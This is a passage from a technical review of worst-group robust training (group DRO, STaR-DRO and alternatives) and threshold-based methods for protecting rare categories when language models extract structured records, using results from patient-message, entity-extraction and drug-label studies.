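Average accuracy drops by far the most on the chest X-rays, where the groups combine race, sex and whether the scan shows any finding. A worst-group accuracy of 22.0% with an average of 90.8% is consistent with a rare label that the model hardly ever predicts. If so, much of the change is a shift in the balance between misses and false alarms. The other robust methods that Ye and colleagues tested on these scans lowered the average even more, to between 75.2% and 78.7%.

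In the two Waterbirds rows, both from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, last-layer retraining came within half a point of group DRO on the worst group and scored 4.3 points higher on average. Almost all of group DRO's loss in average accuracy on this dataset was therefore avoidable. On CelebA, however, last-layer retraining did worse on both measures, scoring 90.6% on average and 80.7% on the worst group, compared with 92.6% and 89.3% for group DRO.

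The large rise in average accuracy on coloured digits comes from the test data. Colour predicts the digit's class in training, and an ordinary model can average 12.9% only if colour misleads it on most of the test images. A model that ignores colour therefore scores higher on every measure. Ye and colleagues saw the same effect in their own version of this test, where the average rose from 76.3% to 96.2%. These results show that a worst-group method can raise the average when the mix of groups changes between training and testing, but they are not evidence that it can protect the worst group without lowering the average when the mix stays the same.

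The average also rose in Chen and colleagues' language-model experiments, which involved no such reversal. Plain group DRO beat a fixed mixture of subjects on all six benchmarks, and the mean over the three subjects rose from 30.5% to 31.9%. Two existing schedules that follow each subject's learning progress beat plain group DRO on four of the six, by less than a point each time. The noise-resistant version of group DRO reached a mean of 32.9% and came first on five. Focusing more on lagging subjects helped overall, probably because the fixed mixture used the training budget poorly.

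Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harsher conditions than most of the original papers did. They used small image datasets in which the misleading cue was extremely strong and also present in the validation data. So few minority examples remained for validation that they found the choice of model and settings unreliable. The method that worked most consistently generates altered copies of the training images to break the link between cue and label. It may have done well because it adds information instead of only reweighting existing examples. Delzer and Bender also point out that ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods in earlier independent benchmarks.

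### Tracing the whole curve

Comparing methods by a single average accuracy and a single worst-group accuracy often isn't enough to tell which is better. On CivilComments, Ye and colleagues list Just Train Twice at 91.1% on average and 69.3% on the worst group, BAM at 88.3% and 79.3%, and last-layer retraining at 87.5% and 81.8%. The methods may differ in quality, or they may lie on the same tradeoff curve, in which case each could match the others' results with different settings.

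Kim, Seo and Han address this with class-specific scaling, which multiplies a trained model's score for each class by a chosen factor before the model picks the highest. Varying the factors traces a curve of average accuracy against worst-group accuracy without retraining. In a yes-or-no task, scaling is the same as moving the cut-off. In the example with English and Spanish messages, multiplying the "reaction" score by 7/3 has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 30%, because a "reaction" score of 0.3 becomes 0.7, which equals the "no reaction" score.

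Their measure "robust coverage" condenses the curve into one number. For every level *c* of average accuracy, it takes the best worst-group accuracy among the settings *s* that reach at least that level, then averages over all levels from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1\max_s\bigl\{\text{worst}(s):\text{average}(s)\ge c\bigr\}\,dc$$

When the groups are the four combinations of language and label, worst-group accuracy in the example is 50.0% at the 50% cut-off and 86.7% at the 30% cut-off. With just these two settings, coverage is 0.883 × 0.867 + (0.967 − 0.883) × 0.500, or about 0.81.

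A curve is much better than a point for comparing training methods, because it removes differences that come only from the cut-off. The single number that summarizes the curve, 0.81, is less useful for choosing a system. About 95% of it comes from average accuracies below 88.3%, which are of no use to a hospital that needs at least 95%. That hospital should read the curve at 95% average accuracy instead.

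### Telling a forced trade-off from a poor method

A loss in average accuracy was avoidable if another system does better on both average and worst-group accuracy, so the quickest check is to look for one. On CelebA, one method that protects whichever examples currently have the highest loss, without using groups, scored 82.5% on average and 64.4% on the worst group. Group DRO scored 92.9% and 88.9% on the same data, so the first method could have avoided most of its 13-point loss in average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between two versions of their own method on Waterbirds. Refreshing the list of repeated examples every 10 passes gave 89.2% and 77.1%, and refreshing it every 50 gave 93.1% and 88.6%. Failing to find a better system doesn't prove that a loss was unavoidable, because nobody has tried every system.

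The baseline also warrants suspicion. Reported worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 72.6% across these papers, while average accuracy stays between 97.0% and 97.3%. A developer may raise worst-group accuracy by several points just by tuning the existing system for it. Any new method should have to beat that tuned system on the same mix of test data.

Training a separate model for each group is a more informative test, and Słowik and colleagues recommend doing it before using group DRO. Suppose the shared system scores 60% on Spanish messages.

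- If a model built only for Spanish also scores about 60%, other groups are not the obstacle. Shifting weight to Spanish would hurt English for little return, and the developer should look for more data, better labels or a different model.
- If the Spanish model scores 85% and the English model does no better than the shared system, the information is there and the shared system is failing to use it. A better training method may be able to recover it cheaply.
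- If both separate models do well and no shared system matches them after serious effort, the trade-off comes from sharing one model. It is forced for that design, but a larger model or two separate ones could avoid it.

Small groups complicate this test. A model trained on 26 examples may do badly only because it has so few, and a shared model could beat it by learning from related text. Słowik and colleagues accept that if a shared system beats the estimated best score for a group, the estimate was wrong.

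In extraction, the test also needs to change when the groups are categories, because a model trained only on serious reactions could give everything that label. The developer should instead train an extractor on the full set of messages to find only serious reactions, and compare its precision and recall with the shared system's. If this extractor finds many more serious reactions at the same precision, the organisation can run it alongside the shared system without changing performance on symptoms.

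## Does robust training help when language models extract structured records?

Robust training can improve extraction a little, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it protects rare categories. In the most direct test, on patient messages, a modified group DRO called STaR-DRO raised label F1 by an average of 1.1 points across four language models, while standard group DRO lowered it on three of the four. The researchers don't report F1 for individual categories. In other extraction tasks, giving rare categories extra weight often had no effect or made results worse. One study improved results on them much more by adding examples, and most of the apparent loss in its average performance came from errors in the reference labels.

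### The patient-message dataset

Fodeh and colleagues tested STaR-DRO on EPPC Miner, their set of electronic patient-provider communication (EPPC) messages, with 448 for training and 752 for testing. The model reads one sentence, with its neighbours for context and a marker for who is speaking to whom, and returns a label, a sub-label and supporting words for each record. The marker matters because some pairs of labels, such as PartnershipPatient and PartnershipProvider, cover largely the same behaviour by different speakers.

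The research team first annotated 100 messages together to agree on how to apply the scheme. Two annotators then independently labelled 650 messages in 13 batches, and senior investigators settled the disagreements. The annotators' agreement (kappa) averaged 0.74, rising from 0.67 in the first batch to 0.76 in the last. That is reasonable for a scheme this subtle, but these figures don't measure agreement on the rare labels separately.

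The nine labels have between 26 and 930 annotations each, and the 38 sub-labels have between 2 and 333. A sub-label with two annotations has too few for both training and testing, so no training method could show an effect on it.

### How STaR-DRO sets its weights

Group DRO shifts training weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. Fodeh and colleagues see several problems with using it to train language models on small batches. Many groups are missing from any one batch, and the losses of the others are noisy. Every group keeps some weight even after the model has learned it. The weights can also swing widely, and because they add up to 1, raising one lowers the rest.

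STaR-DRO, short for stateful Tsallis reweighting, changes each part of the update. In the main version, every record counts towards the group for its label. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. It measures the mean loss $\hat L_g$ of each group present in the batch and blends it into a running average, $\bar L_g\leftarrow(1-\rho)\bar L_g+\rho\hat L_g$. The share $\rho$ given to the new batch falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training.
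2. It divides each running average by the mean over the groups present, weighted by their counts. The result, $a_g$, is above 1 for groups harder than average. Groups missing from the batch get $a_g=0$.
3. It updates the group weights $q_g$, using a step size $\eta$ and a setting *p* called the order:

$$q_g\leftarrow\Bigl[\,q_g^{\,p-1}+(p-1)\,\eta\,a_g-t\,\Bigr]_+^{1/(p-1)}$$

4. It turns the weights into multipliers, where *G* is the number of groups, *U* is a ceiling and $\gamma$ sets the curvature:

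$$m_g=1+(U-1)\,e_g^{\gamma},\qquad e_g=\max\Bigl(0,\frac{Gq_g-1}{G-1}\Bigr)$$

5. It multiplies each record's loss by its group's multiplier and takes the weighted average.

In the third step, *t* is the number that makes the new weights add up to 1, and the brackets turn negative values into zero, so a group can end up with no weight. As *p* approaches 1, the update approaches the one in ordinary group DRO, which never gives a group zero weight.

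This calculation uses the three groups from the earlier group DRO example, with equal weights and the same number of records per group in the batch. The order is 2 and the step is 0.5, to keep the arithmetic simple. The mean loss is 0.533, and *t* is 0.54.

| Group | Loss | Rescaled loss | Before subtracting *t* | New weight | Multiplier (*U* = 10, $\gamma$ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
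| Dose changes | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Serious reactions | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 9.2 |

Fodeh and colleagues use much gentler settings, with an order between 1.1 and 1.3 and a step of at most 0.003. At an order of 1.1 and a step of 0.003, the same losses would raise the weight on serious reactions from 33.3% to only about 33.5%, so the effect has to build up over many updates.

Easy groups lose influence even though the multipliers never fall below 1, because the last step divides by the sum of the multipliers. If the batch in the example has one record of equal length from each group, symptoms and dose changes each fall from 33% of the total weight to 9%, and serious reactions rise to 82%. The ceiling on the multipliers limits this loss. Fodeh and colleagues present the minimum of 1 as a way to help hard groups without suppressing easy ones, but this is only partly true.

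### F1 under three kinds of training

All the models started from the same detailed instruction and trained for three passes over the data, with robust weights switched on from the second pass. The table gives F1 on labels and then on sub-labels:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
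| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |

Group DRO lowered both scores on the three smaller models, by an average of 1.9 points on labels and 1.6 on sub-labels, and raised both on the largest. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to use the extra signal. Alternatively, group DRO may have needed different settings on the smaller models. The paper lists the ranges used for STaR-DRO's settings but reports no comparable search for group DRO.

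STaR-DRO did better than group DRO on every model. Its largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning, 2.2 points on labels, came on the 70B model, where precision and recall both rose. F1 on the supporting words fell on all four models, by at most 0.65 points.

The paper's statement that STaR-DRO improves both scores at all four model sizes is wrong, because label F1 on the 1B model fell from 77.86 to 77.78. The sub-label gain on that model is also 0.84 points rather than 1.24, because the published precision (61.41) and recall (65.97) for ordinary fine-tuning give an F1 of 63.61, not 63.21.

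For the smaller models, the wording of the instruction used in training mattered more than the choice between robust and ordinary training. With ordinary fine-tuning, a detailed instruction that included rules for telling similar labels apart raised the 1B model's label F1 from 66.54 to 77.86. On the 70B model, it added only 0.26 points, far less than STaR-DRO did.

### Taking the method apart

Fodeh and colleagues removed one component at a time on the 3B model. The F1 columns show the change in points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the loss columns show the mean of the group losses on validation data.

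| Training | Loss, rare groups | Loss, frequent groups | Loss, all groups | Label F1 | Sub-label F1 | Supporting-words F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.3131 | 0.3582 | 0.3281 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 0.2862 | 0.3317 | 0.3014 | −2.11 | −1.35 | +0.41 |
| STaR-DRO | 0.2855 | 0.3086 | 0.2932 | +1.13 | +1.13 | −0.46 |
| Without the bounded multipliers | 0.2912 | 0.3463 | 0.3096 | −0.55 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
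| Without the running average | 0.2978 | 0.3351 | 0.3103 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Without the rescaling | 0.3077 | 0.3408 | 0.3187 | +0.27 | +1.03 | −0.23 |

The full method has the best label and sub-label F1 and the lowest losses. Removing the multipliers or the running average eliminates nearly all of the gain on both labels and sub-labels. Removing the rescaling eliminates most of the gain on labels but little of the gain on sub-labels. Two other robust versions in the table also improve both, by smaller amounts, although Fodeh and colleagues describe the full method as the only one that does.

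More importantly, no row tests the sparse update by itself. Group DRO differs from STaR-DRO in every component, so its poor results don't show that the ability to give groups zero weight matters. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because every group kept some weight in the default configuration on the 3B model. Groups reached exactly zero only under extreme settings, which put more than 94% of the weight on two labels and which Fodeh and colleagues advise against. A late start or too small a step left all nine weights between 9.3% and 11.3%, which amounts to ordinary training. A developer who tries the method should therefore plot the weights as well as the loss during training.

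Regularisation mattered too, as Sagawa and colleagues found for group DRO on images. Raising the penalty on large parameter values from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss of all nine groups under STaR-DRO, by 0.016 to 0.068. For comparison, STaR-DRO lowered the mean group loss by 0.035 relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger penalty also narrowed the range of group losses by a third, from about 0.12 to 0.08, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly half.

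### Group loss is not F1

Fodeh and colleagues measure robustness by the loss on each group instead of its F1 because the model generates a whole structured answer, including the copied words, field names and punctuation. Training changes the probabilities of all these tokens. Every such change affects the loss, but F1 changes only when a final decision does. They expect loss and F1 to move in the same direction, though not proportionally.

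That is a fair reason to report loss, but it doesn't justify leaving out F1 by category, which they could have calculated from the same outputs. Their own results also show that loss can improve while F1 gets worse. On the 3B model, group DRO cut the mean group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, but label F1 fell by 2.1 points. Among the four robust versions other than full STaR-DRO, a lower mean group loss always came with a lower label F1.

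Mean loss can fall even as accuracy gets worse. Suppose a model chooses between two labels for each of two items. It gives the correct label a probability of 51% on the first item and 10% on the second, so it gets one right, and its mean loss is 1.49. After more training, the probabilities are 45% and 30%. The mean loss has fallen by a third, to 1.00, but both answers are now wrong. Loss can also fall because the model assigns higher probabilities to easy tokens, such as field names, that don't matter to users.

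Some of the disagreement may arise because the losses were measured on validation messages and the F1 scores on test messages. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so it is unclear which messages were used for validation.

Fodeh and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their training objective does not match what they evaluate. They propose applying the robust weights to an additional training objective that directly scores the choice of label and sub-label, but they have not tested this.

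### Which groups gained

STaR-DRO lowered the group loss in 70 of 72 combinations of model and label. The paper's text mentions seven models, but its list has eight (four Llama, two Qwen and two Gemma), which is consistent with 72 combinations at nine labels per model. Both exceptions were on Gemma 2 9B. The larger was a 9.0% increase in loss on SharedDecisionProvider, a label with 57 annotations that covers part of shared decision-making, which the researchers regard as clinically important.

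The biggest reduction was for PartnershipPatient on the 70B model, where the loss halved from 0.496 to 0.247. This group was hard but not rare; with 839 annotations, it is the second most common label in the data. Rare groups were not harder in general either. Before any robust training, the 3B model's mean loss was 0.313 on rare groups (fewer than 50 annotations) and 0.358 on frequent ones (at least 100). The published averages imply six rare labels and three frequent ones.

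Measured by loss, the six rare labels in this dataset were not the hardest to predict. STaR-DRO had nearly the same loss on them as group DRO (0.2855 versus 0.2862). Almost all of its advantage came from the three frequent labels.

The final group weights follow the same pattern. In the default configuration, the two most common labels held 24.5% and 24.6% of the weight, and the other seven averaged 7.3% each. With the default ceiling of 15, a weight of 24.6% gives a multiplier of about 4.4. A label at 7.3% is below the even share of 11.1% and gets no extra weight.

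PartnershipPatient's difficulty may justify its weight, but the update also favours labels simply for being common, because a label missing from a batch gets a signal of zero. Suppose one label appears in 60% of batches and has average difficulty, while another appears in 2% and is twice as hard. Their average signals are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, so the easier label gains weight 15 times as fast. Fodeh and colleagues used batches of three examples, which will usually contain only a few of the nine labels.

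In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related problem they call frequency bias, in which common groups dominate, even if they are easy, because group weights follow the total loss. Their method, which trains language models on mathematics problems, tracks each group's mean loss and can divide the update by the group's share of the batch. On patient messages, that division would give a rare label a larger update whenever it appeared, but nobody has tested this in extraction.

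### How much of the gain is luck?

Fodeh and colleagues report one score for each setting, without repeated training runs or confidence intervals, so gains of about a point are hard to interpret. Their label counts imply a total of about 2,700, and even with that many test items, a recall of 82% would be uncertain by about 1.4 points either way. A paired comparison on the same messages would be more precise, but it still wouldn't account for variation between training runs.

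Changes unrelated to groups moved F1 by similar amounts. With ordinary fine-tuning on the 8B model, replacing the label names with numbers raised label F1 from 78.61 to 79.32 and sub-label F1 to 66.99, slightly above STaR-DRO's 66.80. On the 3B model, putting extra weight on the tokens that name the label and sub-label gave a sub-label F1 of 66.06, about the same as STaR-DRO's 66.03. These scores are among the highest of the eleven such variants tried on each model, so chance probably inflated them.

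STaR-DRO may have benefited from luck in the same way. Fodeh and colleagues tried ten ways of forming groups and applying the weights on the 3B model, and the version in the main results has the highest label F1, at 79.98. The other nine average 79.04, only 0.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and two score below it.

The sub-label results are more encouraging, because all ten versions beat the 64.90 from ordinary fine-tuning. The nine versions outside the main results average 65.48. But ordinary fine-tuning scored between 65.16 and 65.28 with three other formats for the label names, so part of this gap probably reflects a weak baseline run. The gain on the 70B model is the largest and the most worth repeating with several runs. All eight models date from 2024, and robust training might have less to fix in a newer model.

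### Weighting rare categories in other extraction tasks

Entity extraction, the task of finding names and terms of specified types, provides evidence from repeated runs. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Class Imbalance Adaptation*, compared several ways of handling rare types on three datasets, averaging each score over three training runs. The most common type has 33 times as many examples as the rarest in BioNLP, a set of biomedical abstracts. The ratio is about five in the restaurant reviews and four in the tweets. The table gives macro-F1 and then micro-F1:

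| Training | BioNLP | Restaurant reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.0 / 74.3 | 79.7 / 80.8 | 57.4 / 60.2 |
| Weights inverse to frequency | 68.0 / 70.6 | 79.5 / 80.1 | 57.2 / 61.2 |
| Dice loss (trains on a measure similar to F1) | 70.6 / 74.9 | 80.4 / 81.3 | 59.0 / 62.6 |
| HAMR | 72.7 / 75.4 | 81.1 / 82.1 | 60.2 / 63.7 |

Weighting each type by the inverse of its frequency lowered macro-F1 on all three datasets, by 3.0 points on BioNLP and 0.2 on the others, even though it should improve that measure. *Distilled Rapid Embedding Transfer (DRET)* (2026), which extracts details of clinical trials, warns that strict inverse-frequency weights can make training unstable. One of its variants gives every category a weight of 1 and words outside any category a weight of 0.25.

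Rao and colleagues' method, HAMR, learns a weight for each example instead of fixing one for each type. A small network computes each weight from the example's loss. The main model takes a trial step with these weights, and HAMR then updates the network based on how well the model does on a roughly balanced validation set. HAMR also samples the hardest examples, and examples with similar meaning, more often. It raised both averages on all three datasets. This suggests that improving results on rare types does not have to lower average performance.

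HAMR does not use group DRO, and it has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because the validation examples help set its weights. Rao and colleagues report mean F1 for each quarter of the types, ordered by frequency, rather than the score of the worst type. Their results show that the choice of model can matter more than the training method. Llama 3 8B with HAMR reached a macro-F1 of 42.5 on BioNLP, which is 30 points below DeBERTa, the much smaller 2021 model used for the scores in the table. They attribute this gap to Llama reading text in only one direction.

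### Adding examples instead of weight

In *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on the same task. They trained a small language model to read the opening of a Wikipedia article about a person and generate records of ten properties, such as birth date, nationality and alias. In 12,000 training articles, birth year appeared 10,508 times and alias only 156 times. They then built a smaller training set of 3,472 articles with at least 1,000 examples of every property.

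| Training data and method | Articles with rare properties (macro-F1) | Articles with only frequent properties (macro-F1) | Random articles (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 articles, ordinary training | 77.26 | 97.05 | 86.81 |
| 12,000 articles, rare properties spread evenly over the training splits | 71.92 | 95.29 | 86.45 |
| The same, with extra weight on articles containing rare properties | 74.93 | 96.20 | 86.49 |
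| 3,472 articles, at least 1,000 examples of each property | 89.24 | 89.23 | 79.66 |

The extra weight did not help. Ringwald and colleagues point out that they applied it to all of an article's records at once, so frequent properties in the same article gained weight too. EPPC Miner showed a similar effect. With label-based groups, STaR-DRO had a label F1 of 79.98 when it weighted each record separately, but 78.94 when it gave the whole example one weight.

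The balanced training set raised macro-F1 on articles with rare properties by 12 points, despite being less than a third of the size. But it lowered macro-F1 by 7.8 points on articles with only frequent properties, and micro-F1 by 7.2 points on random articles. Most of this apparent loss may not be real.

The reference records came from an existing database, which omits many true facts. The researchers checked 1,470 apparent errors on the random articles by hand and found that many of the balanced model's were true facts missing from the reference. The balanced model had trailed the model trained on 12,000 articles by 7 points on micro-F1, but with the corrected reference it led by 79.90 to 72.46. The researchers did not correct the reference for articles with only frequent properties, so missing facts may also explain some of the loss there.

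The figure of 1,000 is not a proven minimum. Ringwald and colleagues took it from research on how often a model must see a fact to memorise it, and they tested only one balanced set. Collecting that many examples would also be expensive for a category such as serious reactions. If these make up 1% of items, a random sample would need about 100,000 annotated items to include 1,000 of them. The researchers also made artificial alias examples by putting other people's details into existing articles, but the scores hardly improved, which they attribute to inconsistent and repetitive text.

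Relation extraction has the same imbalance on a larger scale. According to *DOREMI* (2026), one relation accounts for 24% of the 85,932 training examples in Re-DocRED, a collection of documents annotated with relations between entities. *DOREMI* also works by improving the training data for rare relations.

Training may even cause some of the problem. In *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), a trained system had higher micro-F1 than language models prompted with only a few examples, but the prompted models had higher macro-F1, mainly because they did better on rare relations. Rare types are still hard for prompted models, though. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (2026), the best prompted model scored 63.95% micro-F1 and 54.13% macro-F1 on a large event dataset.

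### Regulatory question answering

Compliance teams also use language models to answer questions about regulations. This is not extraction, but it has a similar need for exact references. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on 359 pairs of better and worse answers about EU financial rules. One of their four methods was group robust preference optimisation, which applies the worst-group objective to such pairs. Its abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method. They tested each model on 100 questions.

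| Training | Score from language-model judges (1 to 5) | F1 on cited provisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.959 | 0.245 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers | 2.281 | 0.181 |
| DPO (learns to prefer the better answer) | 2.085 | 0.229 |
| Dr. DPO (DPO made robust to mislabelled pairs) | 2.074 | 0.223 |
| Group robust preference optimisation | 2.056 | 0.229 |

The judges found that the group-robust method improved answers the least. On citations, it only matched plain DPO, and every trained model did worse than the untrained one. The judges' ranking is doubtful because they preferred ordinary fine-tuning, which cited about three times as many provisions as the other trained models and got many of them wrong. It is also unclear whether the group-robust method helped its worst group, because Rakhmasari and colleagues do not state what the groups were or give a score for any of them.

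## Can rare categories be protected without retraining the model?

Rare categories can be partly protected without retraining the model. A developer can give a rare category its own decision threshold, add a second extractor for it, send uncertain items to a person, or have the system return several possible labels instead of one. Each measure can catch more rare items, but each produces more false alarms or more reading for staff. Most also need true examples of the category for setup, and these may be scarce. The clearest evidence for separate thresholds comes from a study of photographs that did not test extraction. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) changed only the thresholds of an ordinary model, and the share of worst-group photographs whose label set contained the right answer rose from 51% to 85%.

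### The price of high recall

Lowering a threshold finds more true items but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a system flags messages that may report a serious reaction. Its precision depends on the prevalence $\pi$ (the share of messages that really report one), the recall $r$, and the false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of the other messages that it flags anyway):

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

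With 1% prevalence, 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%, so about five in six flags are wrong. The table shows the effect for 10,000 messages at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Reactions found | False alarms | Messages to review | Precision | Messages read per reaction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 1,400 | 68% | 1.5 |
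| 1% | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 | 1.9% | 54 |

At two minutes per message, reviewing 590 messages takes about 20 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 333 hours. Reviewing only the 590 would save a lot of time at a clinic whose nurses now read everything, but would add 20 hours of work at one where nobody does. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would cut the review to 194 messages and raise precision to 49%.

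The last few relevant items usually take the most work to find. *SciLitBench* (2026) measured this for literature screening, where several language models vote on whether an abstract is relevant. Precision was 45.0% at a recall of about 95%, 41.1% at about 98% and 27.5% at 100%. For every 100 relevant papers, a person would have to read about 211, 238 or 364 abstracts. Raising recall from 95% to 98% means reading about nine more abstracts for each extra relevant paper, while raising it from 98% to 100% means reading about 63 more for each.

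### A threshold for each category

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compares four ways to set thresholds when a text can have several labels:

- use 0.5 for every label;
- use one shared threshold that gives the best macro-F1;
- give each label the threshold that gives its best F1;
- give each label the threshold at which the classifier applies it as often as the annotators did.

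The last rule makes false alarms and misses equally numerous on the validation data. This is useful for estimating how common a category is, but unsuitable for serious reactions, where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a category must meet a minimum recall, the developer should set its threshold from the scores of held-out true examples, as the umbrella algorithm does.

Tuning a label's threshold on very few examples can leave it too low or too high. In *Interim Report on Human-Guided Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization with Multi-Fidelity Sprints* (2025), the usual search for the best F1 sometimes set the threshold so low that it filtered out almost nothing. One established fix raises the threshold to the highest score seen for the label whenever the label's F1 is poor. The system then hardly ever reports that label, which is the more dangerous error in a safety-critical category.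 Research on thresholds can also leave out the rarest labels. *RAPT* (2026), for example, keeps only the 50 most frequent labels in its hospital records.

A developer might instead calculate the threshold from how serious each kind of error is, as with the 2% cut-off in the earlier example. This works only if a score of 2% means a 2% chance that the label is correct. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) measured the average gap between scores and observed frequencies for news labels. With ordinary training, the gap was 5.0 points for frequent labels and 8.3 for rare ones. With one class-weighted training loss, the gap for rare labels grew to 20.4 points. Giving rare categories extra weight in training can therefore make thresholds calculated this way less reliable for those categories.

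Shrestha and Kim (2026) provide some direct evidence from extraction. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, they used GPT-4.1 to extract 110,664 scored items from US drug labels, and a second language model judged 97.7% of them correct. They then looked for thresholds that would keep errors among the accepted items to 5% or less, with a person checking the rest. A single threshold accepted everything, because the overall error rate was already below 5%. With a separate threshold for each section of the drug label, 41.5% of contraindications, 59.8% of drug interactions and all items on use in children went to a person. Only 74.3% of the items on use in children were correct, but they made up less than 2% of the total.

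These thresholds limit errors among accepted items but cannot recover findings the model failed to extract. On 100 chest X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 found 64.8% of the findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain. Errors also exceeded the limit on these reports. With a single threshold and a limit of 10%, the accepted items were 87.6% correct for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. The method chooses the threshold that just meets the limit on the calibration data, without a safety margin.

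### Getting a score from a model that writes text

Setting a threshold requires a score, but a language model may just write "serious reaction" or leave it out. One solution is to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question for each category and read the probabilities it gives "yes" and "no" as its first word. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) does this with the options in multiple-choice medical questions. This method can recover misses because it produces a score even when the model extracted nothing. For example, if the model answers "no" but gives "yes" a probability of 30%, a threshold of 10% would still flag the message.

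Shrestha and Kim score text that the model has already extracted by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, where tokens are the word pieces that the model writes. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 give a score of 0.73. This score can help to reject a wrong record, but it cannot reveal a record that the model failed to extract.

Some companies' models don't provide these probabilities, including Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, according to *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026). With such models, the developer can run the extraction several times and count how often each record appears. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) ran each of three prompts up to 60 times. Requiring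 a record to appear in more runs improved the overall score at first by removing one-off errors, then lowered it by removing correct records. With a majority rule, the score rose from 0.481 with one run per prompt to 0.520 with 15, and hardly changed after that.

A rare category can require far fewer votes than a common one. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of reporting a particular serious reaction. There is then a 96% chance that at least one of 15 independent runs will report it. But a false alarm with a 1% chance per run has a 14% chance of appearing at least once. Repeating the run also won't help with a reaction that the model never recognises.

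The developer can also ask a model how confident it is. Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, average five such checks for each set of extracted fields. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) compared several kinds of score on invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, using AUC, the chance that a correct field scores higher than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probabilities reached 0.705, stated confidence 0.692, and agreement among five runs 0.744.

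Kumar's own system reached 0.928 by combining 40 signals, including the legibility of the scan and whether a second, differently worded extraction gave the same answer. The system learned from 1,072 fields with known answers and was tested on only 267 others. A rare category may have too few known answers to train such a system, and scan quality is irrelevant to typed messages.

Rewording the instruction, as Marchenko and Somov did, can serve as a crude threshold too.

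### A second extractor for one category

A second extractor helps most when it finds what the main system misses. Suppose the main system finds 80% of serious reactions and the second finds 60%. If their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 92%. If the second finds only reactions that the main system already found, recall stays at 80%. The second extractor can also add false alarms. If 1% of messages report a serious reaction, and each extractor wrongly flags a different 5% of the rest, precision is about 8.5% even with 92% recall.

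Simple rules suit items with a fixed form, such as medical record numbers. A list of the hospital's building names could catch local identifiers that a general model does not recognise. Serious reactions have no fixed form, so their second extractor would more likely be another language model.

However, two language models can miss the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), several models reviewed computer code and data analyses with planted errors. Their combined reports matched only 56.7% of the errors, according to an automatic check.

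How the second model is asked also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find errors in clinical notes by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. Eight versions of the test scored notes with an added or altered fact below their correct counterparts in 79% to 94% of pairs. For notes with an omitted fact, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Asking eight times and combining the answers did not produce a usable detector.

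Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did both steps in one call, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the incomplete notes. For extraction, this suggests having the second model extract the category from the original message and comparing the two sets of records, rather than asking it whether anything is missing.

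### Sending uncertain items to a person

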